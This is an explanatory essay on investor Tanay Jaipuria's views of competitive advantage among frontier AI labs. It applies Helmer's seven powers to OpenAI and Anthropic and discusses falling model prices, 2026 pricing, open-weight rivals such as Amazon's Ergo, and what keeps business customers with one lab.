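# Tanay Jaipuria on competition and lasting advantage among frontier AI labs

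## Who is Tanay Jaipuria, and what does he count as a lasting advantage?

Tanay Jaipuria is a partner at Wing Venture Capital, which invests in young technology companies, and writes a weekly newsletter on the business of technology. According to *Tanay Jaipuria*, his biography on Wing's website, he studied computer science at Columbia and took an MBA at Harvard. He was a consultant at McKinsey and then a product manager at Meta, where his teams improved the ranking of Facebook's news feed and its advertising, and built tools that help creators earn a living on Instagram. His initial focus at Wing had little to do with AI. In *Wing welcomes Tanay Jaipuria as partner*, Garg listed software for single industries, apps that gain customers through use, and infrastructure for web3, the blockchain-based internet. Jaipuria now invests in AI applications and in data and AI infrastructure. His entry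 in NFX's investor database, *Your Intro Paths to Tanay Jaipuria*, lists deals with MadMen AI, Billables AI and Kay.ai, all early rounds of $3 million to $5 million. He therefore has a stake in the question he writes about, because companies like these gain if the firms that train AI models do not capture all the industry's profit.

His free newsletter had reached 179 issues by June 2026, according to Reletter's *Tanay’s Newsletter*. His views on competition among AI companies are spread across these essays and short posts on X, and they do not form one theory. An essay from early 2026 on what makes any advantage last is the natural place to start, but it uses some terms without explaining them.

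### What a moat is

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their main product is a foundation model, a large, general-purpose model that can be used to build many finished products, called applications. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own application. Other companies build theirs by paying to use a lab's model through an API, the interface that lets their software send requests to it. A lab can therefore sell the same model to the public and to companies whose applications compete with its own.

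Investors take the word "moat" from Warren Buffett, who compared a good business to a castle. A moat is an advantage that lets a company keep earning good profits even when rivals try to copy or undercut it. A better product is not a moat by itself. Commoncog's *7 Powers*, a summary of the strategy book Jaipuria relies on, explains that high profits attract imitators who will settle for less, and prices then fall until the business earns no more than its capital could have earned elsewhere. The blog A Smart Bear gives the example of Snapchat, which invented the "Stories" format. Facebook and Instagram copied it, and Snapchat never gained market share from it. A lab with the best current model is in the same position unless something stops its rivals from catching up.

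Hamilton Helmer, a strategy consultant, wrote the book. He calls a moat a "power" and says it needs both a benefit, such as lower costs or higher prices, and a barrier that keeps rivals from getting the same benefit. Many things that founders boast about lack such a barrier. In the podcast interview transcribed in Swell AI's *Transcript for Business strategy with Hamilton Helmer (author of 7 Powers)*, he compared a fast, excellent team to a runner on a treadmill. The company suffers as soon as it stops running, and rivals can copy whatever makes it run well.

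Helmer also puts the idea as an equation, which Commoncog reproduces. The value of a business, measured as the present worth of its future cash, is

M₀ × g × s × m

where M₀ is the current size of the market, g a factor for its discounted growth, s the company's long-run market share, and m its long-run profit margin over and above the cost of capital. The terms multiply. A lab could hold half of an enormous and growing market and still create no value in this sense, if competition drove m to zero. Power is whatever holds up s and m. Helmer adds two provisos that matter a good deal for the labs. He judges one line of business at a time, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's API need separate answers. And he judges power against each competitor in turn, since one rival able to copy the benefit is enough to bring the margin down.

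### Seven powers, and what AI does to each

Software shares fell heavily in early February 2026, after Anthropic added a legal plugin to Cowork, its agent for office work, and investors feared that AI would automate the software business away. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reported in *8 February 2026* that Thomson Reuters lost 15%. The episode became known as the "SaaSpocalypse", from SaaS, software that customers rent by subscription. Brady (2026) was using the name by 12 February in *3 factors that will separate the ‘SaaSpocalypse’ winners from losers*. In *Moats in the Age of AI*, Jaipuria responded to the accompanying claim that everything resembling software becomes interchangeable and no moat survives.

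Jaipuria took Helmer's seven powers one by one and asked how AI affects each. The start-up investor Y Combinator had already adapted the list to AI start-ups in a video that Huang (2025) discusses in *The Ten Moats of the Agentic AI Economy*. Jaipuria's essay is mainly about software companies, and he mentions the labs only twice, each time in a sentence or so.

One idea explains most of Jaipuria's verdicts, though he never states it as a general rule. Some advantages last only because a rival would need a great deal of human work to overcome them. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, weaken these advantages by doing much of that work. An advantage is more durable if it rests on something extra work can't supply.

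Switching costs are the clearest case of the former. They are what a customer loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival, and Jaipuria considers them arguably the main power that software companies have sought. Salesforce, for example, holds years of its customers' sales data, and Workday runs its customers' payroll. Leaving such a vendor used to take months of work by consultants. Now agents can convert the data to the new system's layout, rewrite the connections to other software, produce the training material and run both systems side by side until the new one works. He also argues that if agents do the daily work, it matters less that the staff know the old software. Some risk in moving remains, but he expects that vendors will no longer be able to keep most customers simply because leaving is hard.

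Scale economies exist when the cost per unit falls as volume grows, so that a small company cannot match a large rival's prices. Jaipuria thinks this advantage is weakening for software companies, which used to spread the cost of engineers and support staff over thousands of customers, because a team of twenty with agents can now do work that once took a much larger organisation. He thinks scale still counts in infrastructure and models, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that draw power from it. He offers no figures and hardly any argument for this, although it is the essay's most direct claim about the labs.

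Process power comes from routines that a company has refined for so long that competitors would need a long effort to match them. Toyota's production system is the standard example. Jaipuria thinks agents bring ordinary digital routines to a similar level at every company, which weakens generic process advantages. Routines that use a company's own data hold up better, although competitors may narrow the gap. He does not extend this argument to the chipmaker TSMC's manufacturing skill.

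Jaipuria treats branding as a shortcut that saves buyers from evaluating a product themselves. An agent that can compare every option on price and performance removes much of the need for that shortcut, so brands that rest on marketing lose value. A reputation for reliability may become more valuable, because AI can invent facts, behave unpredictably and create security holes, and a buyer with a lot at stake wants someone to hold accountable.

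Network economies arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Agents can imitate a little of this. A new food-delivery service could have a voice agent call restaurants that never signed up, and a customer's own agent could look for the best price across several services. But Jaipuria concludes that only shallow network effects will weaken, because "marketplace density and trust are structural, not labor-based." Even if the new service's agents call every restaurant in the city, it will still lack nearby couriers at dinnertime and years of ratings showing which restaurants are reliable.

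The distinction is good, but it establishes less about lasting advantage than it seems to, because Helmer's test concerns margins. If customers send agents to compare marketplaces on every order, a dense courier network remains useful, but its owner has to compete on price for each sale and may lose part of the profit. Jaipuria mentions price-hunting agents but doesn't discuss this effect on profit.

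A cornered resource is an asset that competitors cannot get, such as a patent, a licence or exclusive data. In Jaipuria's account, AI strengthens this power most clearly, because models improve with data that nobody else has. He adds that the exclusivity must be real. The big credit-rating agencies meet this condition because regulations and loan contracts refer to their ratings by name. A firm that only collected information from public websites does not, because a language model can now gather and structure the same material cheaply.

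The last power is counter-positioning, in which a newcomer adopts a business model that an established company cannot copy without damaging its existing business, as Netflix did against DVD rental companies. An AI start-up can charge for results where an older vendor charges for each employee who uses the software. Jaipuria considers this a good source of power for getting started, but he notes that established companies have learned that they must sometimes undercut themselves. He adds that the strategy may fail against AI labs, which have no older business to protect.

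He therefore advises founders to look to proprietary data, network effects where the business allows them, and process power that compounds, for which he thinks being "extremely AI-native" is a good start. He says a trusted brand can come later. The advice on process fits poorly with Helmer's framework, because working in an AI-native way looks much like the operational excellence that rivals can mimic. It also fits poorly with Helmer's timetable. In Buteau's summary, a company can establish counter-positioning and cornered resources only before its sales take off, and scale, network economies and switching costs only while it grows by more than 30 to 40% a year. Process power and branding take so long to form that they appear only once growth has slowed.

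Others agree with the rest of Jaipuria's view. Alex (2026), in *Venture Chronicles*, reports a framework that Jake Saper of the venture firm Emergence published the same February, in which stickiness that comes from human workflows erodes while networks built on data and trust gain from agents. Morningstar's *AI isn’t an economic moat killer, but it will disrupt industries* reports a review of the moat ratings of 132 companies, which separates workflow habits from infrastructure, proprietary data and network effects in much the same way. This agreement gives his view some support, but these are forecasts by people reasoning from similar lists of moats, not counts of customers who have left.

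### OpenAI as a worked example

Jaipuria's essay discusses AI labs under only two of the seven powers, scale and counter-positioning, so applying all seven to OpenAI means inferring from his reasoning.

Scale is the natural candidate for a lasting advantage. A lab pays to train a model once, however much the model is used, while each answer adds a small cost. Labs measure use in tokens, units of text of roughly a short word or less. Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $1 billion. A lab that sells 1,000 trillion tokens over the model's life must recover $1 of training cost on every million tokens, while a rival that sells 100 trillion must recover $10. The barrier is that the smaller lab would have to sell at a heavy loss until it won a comparable share. A rival that sells 800 trillion tokens must recover only $1.25 per million, so it faces almost no barrier. Scale may therefore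 shut out small entrants without giving OpenAI an advantage over Google or Anthropic, and by Helmer's rule one equal rival willing to cut its price is enough to rule out a lasting advantage. Evans had come close to this point in a blog post about OpenAI's Deep Research tool, where he wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the labs have "no moat or defensibility except access to capital".

Counter-positioning could help OpenAI against software vendors that depend on per-employee fees, for the reason Jaipuria gives. It doesn't help against Anthropic, which also has no older business to protect. Against Google, it would work only while Google held back to protect its search advertising. Evans judged in Benedict's Newsletter (2026) that the established companies had already matched OpenAI's technology and were pressing their advantage through their own products and distribution (their existing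 ways of reaching users).

In the same issue, Evans wrote that OpenAI has a large user base but limited stickiness and no network effect. By Jaipuria's standard, that seems right for a chatbot, since one person's conversation doesn't improve another's. Saper defines network effects more broadly, to include cases where every user makes the product smarter. OpenAI arguably meets that definition because it can learn from what its users do. But if the effect were strong, the lab with the most users should have gained a clear lead in quality, and Evans saw the other labs catch up.

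Labs also seem to have few cornered resources. The public web is open to anyone who can collect it. OpenAI has exclusive records of its users' conversations, but its larger rivals have records of their own. A rare group of talented people can count as a cornered resource, as in Helmer's example of Pixar, which Jaipuria repeats, but researchers can resign. Helmer's timetable suggests that it is too early to credit any lab with branding or process power. In the February 2026 announcement that Alex quotes, Anthropic, OpenAI's nearest counterpart, said that its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Helmer expects these two powers to form when growth is much slower.

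This leaves switching costs, which a fast-growing lab still has time to build, for instance through a chatbot's memory of its user. *Up the Stack*, a paper on the economics of AI, argues that competition will push the price of running a model towards the cost of running it. It argues that labs are most likely to find lasting profit in the layers above the model, at the risk of locking business customers in. This makes switching costs look even more important, but Jaipuria expects lock-in to fade in those layers. If agents can move a company off Salesforce in a few weeks, they can presumably move it off an OpenAI product too, unless what ties a customer to a lab is different in kind from the data and habits that tied it to older software.

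## Does competition turn AI models into a commodity?

If customers can leave a lab easily, its profit margin depends on how much better its model is than the next one. Commoditization happens when rival products become interchangeable, so that the price falls towards the cost of supply. Jaipuria wrote about this fall in price in a 2024 essay addressed mainly to founders.

### The case for nearly free intelligence

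Jaipuria's *The plummeting cost of intelligence* starts from a chart by the investor Elad Gil. The chart tracks OpenAI's price for output as good as that of GPT-4, its best model in early 2023. That price fell about 240-fold in 18 months, from $180 per million tokens to under $1. It halved about every 2.3 months, a pace that would cut it about 39-fold in a year. Some profiles credit the finding about the price drop to Jaipuria rather than Gil.

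Jaipuria gives five causes, beginning with competition. Meta and others had matched GPT-4 with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers therefore had to compete with each other, as did the companies that host these models for customers. Every host of Meta's Llama 3.1 sells the same model, so hosts can compete only on price, speed or service.

He adds that market forces alone can't bring prices down this far. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, also has to become cheaper. Amazon said its Inferentia chips, designed for inference, cut the cost of each request by up to 70% compared with similar machines it rents out. Better software also lowers the cost of each answer by keeping expensive chips busy more of the time.

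The third cause is that small models have caught up with older large ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 roughly equalled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from a year earlier. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with about a ninth as many needs about a ninth of the arithmetic for each token. Developers can improve a small model through distillation, which trains it on the outputs of a larger one so that it picks up much of the larger model's skill at a particular task. They can also reduce the memory a model needs through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. Eight billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a cheaper chip can hold them, usually with some loss of accuracy.

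Jaipuria's fourth cause is new model designs. Nearly all leading models were transformers, which relate each new token to all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. State space models instead carry forward a summary of fixed size. His evidence was thin, since the examples he cited had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The last cause is running models on the user's own device, where an extra answer costs little more than electricity. He mentioned people running the small Llama 3 on laptops. By November 2026, the developer Simon Willison was running a model more than three times that size on his own laptop.

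When Jaipuria wrote the essay, OpenAI had just released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes more computing for each request. He allowed that costs might rise for a time, but correctly expected other models to catch up and prices to resume their fall. By May 2025, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier 2025, Epoch AI) listed R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, alongside OpenAI's newer o3 as models of this kind. A personal blog post, *The falling cost of intelligence*, estimates that the price of o1's level of ability fell 300-fold, from $15 per million tokens in September 2024 to 5 cents in 2026 with GLM 4.7 Flash, although the blog grades models loosely, by comparing them to students and professors.

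### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

The research group Epoch AI measured the fall in prices more carefully, tracking the price of reaching a given score on each of six tests over about three years, up to early 2025. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, almost the same pace as in Gil's chart. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch was unsure they would continue.

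The close match is partly luck, because Epoch lists the original GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens, not $180. The price of "GPT-4-level" performance also depends on the test, so a cheap model that replaces GPT-4 for one job may not replace it for another. Fourteen months after GPT-4's release, matching its score on the science questions cost 13 cents per million tokens, a 288-fold drop. Matching its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, still cost $2.19, a 17-fold drop.

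Even so, all these measurements support Jaipuria's main claim that a given level of ability soon becomes cheap. He therefore tells founders not to worry too much about inference costs, and to think about products that would make sense at a tenth or a hundredth of the current price. He doesn't conclude that models will become commodities.

Falling prices alone don't show that AI models are becoming a commodity. Suppose a lab spends $20 to produce a million tokens and sells them for $40. If better chips and smaller models cut its cost to 20 cents and it then charges 40 cents, the price has fallen 100-fold, but the lab still keeps half of every dollar. Three of the five causes Jaipuria gives for falling prices lower costs in this way. Of the other two, competition reduces the lab's margin, and running models on a laptop can mean the lab makes no sale.

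### What the best models cost

The price of the best models has fallen far less than the price of any fixed level of ability. Business Today's *Unlimited demand for intelligence* (2026) cited a social media post that put the price of GPT-4 at $60 per million output tokens at launch, and the price of the same ability at under $1 by February 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its best model for general use. The price of the best model therefore fell by about a third over more than three years, while the price of GPT-4's ability fell by over 98%.

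Labs charge separately for the text a customer sends (input) and the text the model writes (output). Anthropic cut its price by 20%, to $40, on 9 November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with the same cut and the same price (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Google doubled the price of its flagship models on 1 December (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). The labs also sell much cheaper models. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) and *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) give Anthropic's prices for two of them.

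| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Earlier price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $10 / $50 (Fable 5.1) | Franzen |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $10 / $50 (GPT-6 Astra) | Willison |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 (introductory) | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $5 / $25 (Opus 5) | Vonk |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Willison |
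| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | | Aleinikov |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's identical prices are hard to interpret. They could reflect commoditization at the top of the market, since interchangeable products tend to sell at one price. But two sellers with few serious rivals can also settle on the same price well above their costs. The 80-fold difference in output price between Fable and Haiku is clearer evidence. Customers still buy the best model, so many of them evidently don't regard a cheap one as a substitute.

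Cheaper tokens also don't always make a job cheaper. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens are 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's, but at the highest effort setting its drawing cost 89 cents, up from 63. One setting lower, the drawing cost 18 cents, down from 34. Each figure comes from a single drawing, but the results fit Cottier's observation that reasoning models keep improving as their users spend more on running them. A customer who always wants the best available answer can end up paying more while tokens get cheaper.

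A lab's premium for a particular model can disappear within weeks, sometimes because the lab itself releases a cheaper one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, only weeks after Fable 5.1, and said it matched Fable 5.1 on most work. Opus 5.5's input and output tokens cost 60% less. Agents save less because they reread their earlier work at every step, and the special rate for rereading is only 20% lower. Seven weeks later, Anthropic had Fable 5.2 to sell at the higher price.

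The blog post *How Much Will Intelligence Cost in the Future?* (2024) anticipated this pattern. It accepted that prices were collapsing, but argued that a lab with a much better model could charge a premium until competitors caught up, especially if the chips to run it were scarce. This seems to describe 2026 better than either simple commoditization or a lasting advantage. In Helmer's terms, the lab is still on the treadmill, since the premium lasts only as long as it keeps producing better models.

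### The price rises of 2026

Anthropic also raised prices for some customers, which a seller of a true commodity could hardly do without losing them. In May 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic's customers felt strained by price increases, and that the software company ServiceNow had already spent its full-year budget for Anthropic's tools. ServiceNow's spending is weaker evidence than the price increases, because a customer that pays by use can also run through its budget early by using more. In August, Anthropic's plan for large companies cost $20 a month per employee plus all use at API rates, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*.

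Subscribers to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a less visible price rise, which paddo (2026) calculates in *The Raise That Is a Cut*. If the standard weekly allowance was 100, a temporary bonus had raised it to 150 since May, and Anthropic then fixed it at 125 from 14 September. Users got 25% more than the old standard but 17% less than they were used to. For someone who used the whole allowance, each unit of work became 20% more expensive than during the bonus, though it was still 20% cheaper than before it. Anthropic also charges more for access to its best model, Fable. The $100 monthly subscription includes some use of it, while subscribers at $20 must buy credits (Anthropic, *Plans & pricing*).

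Other price changes went in customers' favour. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of its mid-range Sonnet 5 by 50% in September but cancelled the rise in August, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a Japanese log of AI price changes. OpenAI also dropped a planned cut to the allowance in its $200 subscription. This is roughly how a lab would behave if it had pricing power at the top of its range but little in the middle, although cheaper inference could also explain why Anthropic no longer needed the rise.

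Google said from the start that its lower flagship rates were introductory, so its doubling of them is weaker evidence of pricing power than it might seem. Even at the new price, its flagships cost half as much as Fable 5.2. Google also plans to double the price of two cheaper models in January 2027. It is too early to tell whether customers will accept that increase, but if they do, it will be evidence against the view that competition has already removed pricing power from the cheaper models.

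### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the most likely source of commoditization, since any company with enough chips can host one and undercut the others on price. The important question for the labs is how long these models take to catch up. In April 2026, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 materially better than every other model at some tasks in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model that scored 65% on Amazon's private coding test, against 55% for GPT-5.5. On that test, an open-weight model took little more than seven months to overtake a closed model that had been among the best.

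By December the closed models had moved on as well. Amazon's comparison included Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's two strongest general models:

| Test (score out of 100) | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Opus 5.5 (closed) | Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public coding test | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
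| AI SWE, Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

The open-weight models match or beat the closed ones on the first public test, but the closed models win easily on the private tests. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can't tune their models to tasks they have never seen. The closed models win there even though Amazon's choice of tasks, if it favours anyone, should favour Ergo. Their lead is largest on very long tasks, where customers have most to gain from an agent that can work alone.

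The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 on the private coding test. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at $1.41 a task, which implies about $14 for Opus. For 100 tasks, Ergo would cost $141 and solve 65, while Opus would cost about $1,410 and solve 85. Each of the 20 extra solutions therefore costs about $63. Many companies pay more than that for an hour of an engineer's time, so for them Opus is the better purchase when a failed task takes an engineer an hour to fix.

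The ratio differs from job to job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien gave both models a podcast transcript to turn into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost 21 to 35 cents and Opus $1.04. Both took the same time, but Opus found 32 working links to Ergo's 20, and prompted him before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien thought this was worth three to five times the price, which he could afford at a dollar an episode, but a company processing a million transcripts a month might well decide otherwise.

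Ergo also suits buyers who want control. Customers can run it on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). This matters to a company that doesn't want to send its records to a lab.

Many buyers will want both kinds of model. If a company can check automatically whether a task succeeded, it can try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. On the figures above, that would cost about $6.30 a task instead of $14, and should solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone. Anthropic would still get its price for the hardest third of the work but would lose the rest to Ergo.

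## What keeps customers with one AI lab?

A company that sends easy tasks to Ergo and hard ones to Anthropic's Opus can move the hard ones to another lab's model if that model handles them better next month. A lab therefore needs more than a good model to keep its customers between releases. Jaipuria first approached this problem from the start-ups' side, in advice to those that build on the labs' models.

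### The model and the product

In 2023, AI start-ups were often dismissed as "wrappers", thin products around OpenAI's model. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to build a defensible startup*, Jaipuria asked how much of a start-up's work would still matter once the next model came out. Prompts, the instructions a product sends to the model, were the easiest to add and the most likely to lose their value. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of one task, was only a little safer. For example, some companies had tuned models to write sales emails, but if GPT-4 wrote them equally well without tuning, any newcomer could match those companies by using it. He saw more lasting value in specialised work such as legal contracts, though that also depended on how good the next model was.

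Private data was a better defence. A support chatbot can't do much without the company's help pages and past tickets, so someone has to win that company as a customer, connect its records and fit the product into the staff's routine. That work gives the customer a reason to stay. Jaipuria thought it was work that model vendors were "unlikely to do at scale by themselves", so some of the value would remain with the application.

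He was advising founders, but his reasoning also suggests a problem for a lab that sells both models and products. Each better model can wipe out thin products, and the lab's own chatbot may pick up their users. But where private data matters, the application's maker deals with the customer and can replace the underlying model, perhaps without the customer noticing. To avoid being just a supplier, the lab can build the application itself, but then it competes with companies that buy its models.

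Companies that build on a lab's models can retaliate by switching models when the lab competes with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited in Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Claude Code, built its Composer 2.5 model on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Both examples fit Jaipuria's account of where the value lies, since a company with its own customers could change the model its product uses.

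His forecast about the labs has held up less well. Claude now connects to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and financial databases, and Deloitte has made it available to more than 470,000 employees. The forecast is still partly right because he specified "by themselves", and consulting firms such as PwC do some of the integration work for Anthropic's customers.

### Subscribers and developers

In October 2024 Jaipuria published a breakdown of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, using estimates from the research company FutureSearch. About 73% of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, while about 85% of Anthropic's came from its API. The OpenAI figure matches the company's own forecast that ChatGPT would bring in $2.7 billion of its $3.7 billion in sales that year, according to financial documents reviewed by the New York Times (quoted in Willison, 2024). *A breakdown of OpenAI's revenue*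 (dschwarz, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), which presents earlier FutureSearch estimates, gives the API a smaller share than that forecast implies, at $510 million of a $3.4 billion run-rate in June, or 15%.

A lab needs different advantages to keep consumers than to keep developers. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot seldom compares models and tends to return to the app they know, so a familiar brand, a place on the phone's home screen and a memory of past conversations all help keep them. A developer who buys through the API can test several models on the actual job and choose the cheapest that passes. Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur of Princeton University point out in *Up the Stack* that changing supplier takes little work, because routing software can send the same request to any lab. A lab that depends on developers therefore has to win them again with each release or sell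 them something besides tokens.

Anthropic's revenue is also more concentrated than a subscription business's would be. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one would, on average, cut its sales by about 5%.

Since 2024 OpenAI has moved towards business customers like Anthropic's. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that more than half of third-quarter revenue came from businesses (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). ChatGPT may still bring in at least half of revenue, because a company that buys it for its staff counts as a business customer.

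Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from metered use and 21% from subscriptions. Metered use includes more than the API, because large companies also pay by the token when their staff use Claude and Claude Code. Anthropic may therefore have become much more of a product company than the small decline from the old 85% to 79% suggests.

### Advertising, brand and distribution

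A large free audience is worth most to a company that can sell advertisements. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT's free version and in Go, a low-priced subscription. Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of advertising and built a Super Bowl campaign around the pledge. On 5 February 2026 Jaipuria called the pledge a "strategy credit" on X, using the technology analyst Ben Thompson's term for a virtue that requires little sacrifice from a company. Claude had few free users, so Anthropic was giving up little income.

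Emarketer's forecast supports Jaipuria's view. The research firm expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October gave no sign of an advertising business, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

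Anthropic's pledge not to show advertisements can be clever even if it costs Anthropic little, because OpenAI would lose far more by making the same pledge. Helmer calls this asymmetry counter-positioning, though Jaipuria didn't take the point that far. The effect is probably small, because OpenAI's advertising test left out its more expensive plans, so the customers who pay most had no advertisements to escape.

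Brand may matter more to businesses than one would expect. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, tracks how many of its US business customers pay for each AI service. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, observed in *How did Anthropic do it?* in early 2026 that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was cheaper than Claude Code and about as good, yet Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. He wondered whether the moat was cultural, with Claude becoming the model that fashionable people wanted to be seen using. If customers pay more for an equal product, Anthropic has the benefit Helmer requires. But a few months of popularity are weak evidence of a barrier, since fashions can change quickly.

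Distribution is a firmer advantage, though the two independent labs have less of it than Google and Microsoft. Kharazian thought OpenAI's came from being the first AI most people used, which they then kept using at work. Anthropic's came from engineers and other early enthusiasts who recommended it at work. Google already sells office software to most businesses and includes Gemini with it. An assistant bundled with software a company already pays for seems free, so a separate lab can hardly charge less. Ramp found that only 4.7% of businesses paid Google for AI in February, but its count misses many that get Gemini with their office software.

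Jaipuria warned founders in 2023 that Microsoft and Google would add AI to their office software. The warning applies equally to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also reaches many customers through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can all offer those customers other models.

An audience also has to bring in more than it costs. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by August 2026, but OpenAI was losing money on consumers in March because it subsidised their use (Axios, *The AI spending flip*, 2026). By December, it reportedly wanted employees to prioritise short-term revenue over a larger user base (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

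### What survives when memory can move

In March 2026 Anthropic released a tool that imports a user's history from other chatbots, and Jaipuria wrote on X on 3 March, "So much for memory as a moat." Many people had expected memory to keep users from switching, because after a year of conversations a chatbot has notes on a person's job, family and preferences that a rival's chatbot lacks.

He was right about this kind of memory, because it is mostly text, which is easy to copy. The remark also fits his view that agents weaken any advantage that depends on switching being hard work. But other things can also tie a customer to a lab, and Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs' future profits to depend on those.

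Narayanan and Kapur start from a result in economics called the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two labs sell equally good models and each spends $2 to produce a million tokens. If one charges $4, the other can take its customers by charging $3.90. The first then drops to $3.80, and so on until both charge $2, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models come unusually close to the conditions for this, because the leading labs have similar models and similar costs, and customers can switch easily. Their forecast is for a time when models improve more slowly, so the premium prices of 2026 don't refute it, but it is also hard to test now.

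Their model for an escape is business software, which has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because replacing it is so painful. They group the possible moats for the labs' products into five kinds:

- embedding, when a customer's documents, custom instructions and working routines build up around one lab's product;
- ecosystems, when other companies build on the product and make it more useful;
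- commercial terms, such as long contracts, prepaid credits and bundles;
- behaviour, including staff skills, trust and attachment to a model's manner;
- pricing by results, which would let a lab with a captive customer charge for more of the value it creates.

They concede that several of these are weak so far. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed to create an ecosystem, and the labs can't yet measure most customers' results well enough to charge for them.

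Jaipuria's distinction between labour and everything else helps to sort the other obstacles to switching labs. An agent can copy documents and rewrite instructions for a new model. A customer can't take a fine-tuned model to another lab, but if it kept its training examples, it can tune another model. Testing is harder to avoid. A bank that has spent months checking how one model handles loan applications must repeat much of that work for the next, and someone at the bank must still accept the risk. The same is true when a lab replaces its own model, however, so testing is more a reason to keep the current model than to stay with its lab.

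The same is true of affection for a chatbot's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until it brought the model back. They were attached to that particular model, and a lab breaks such attachments when it replaces its models every few months.

A contract binds a customer until it expires, however much agents improve. But Anthropic's customers have committed to surprisingly little. According to Sacra, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, which is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. The true commitment may be larger, because accounting rules let companies leave some short or usage-based contracts out of this total.

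The strongest potential reason for customers to stay with one lab is what its agent learns on the job. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as the first major release designed to work like a colleague instead of a tool. Such an agent could learn things that often nobody has written down, such as which manager must approve a refund or why the sales team ignores a certain report. Narayanan and Kapur argue that if the customer can't export that knowledge, the lock-in would be worse than with any business software. Jaipuria's reasoning suggests, though he hasn't said so himself, that a rival's agent could learn the same things from the same messages if the customer controls the records. Lock-in may therefore depend on who stores the agent's working history, and large customers will probably bargain over that before they sign.

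PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a better rival model would not dislodge Claude Code, because customers have built it into their compliance rules and the systems that test and release their software. It also argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs last. Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. The two findings are compatible, because Claude Code can keep its users while the model inside it changes, but Anthropic clearly has to keep updating that model.

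### What business buyers did in 2026

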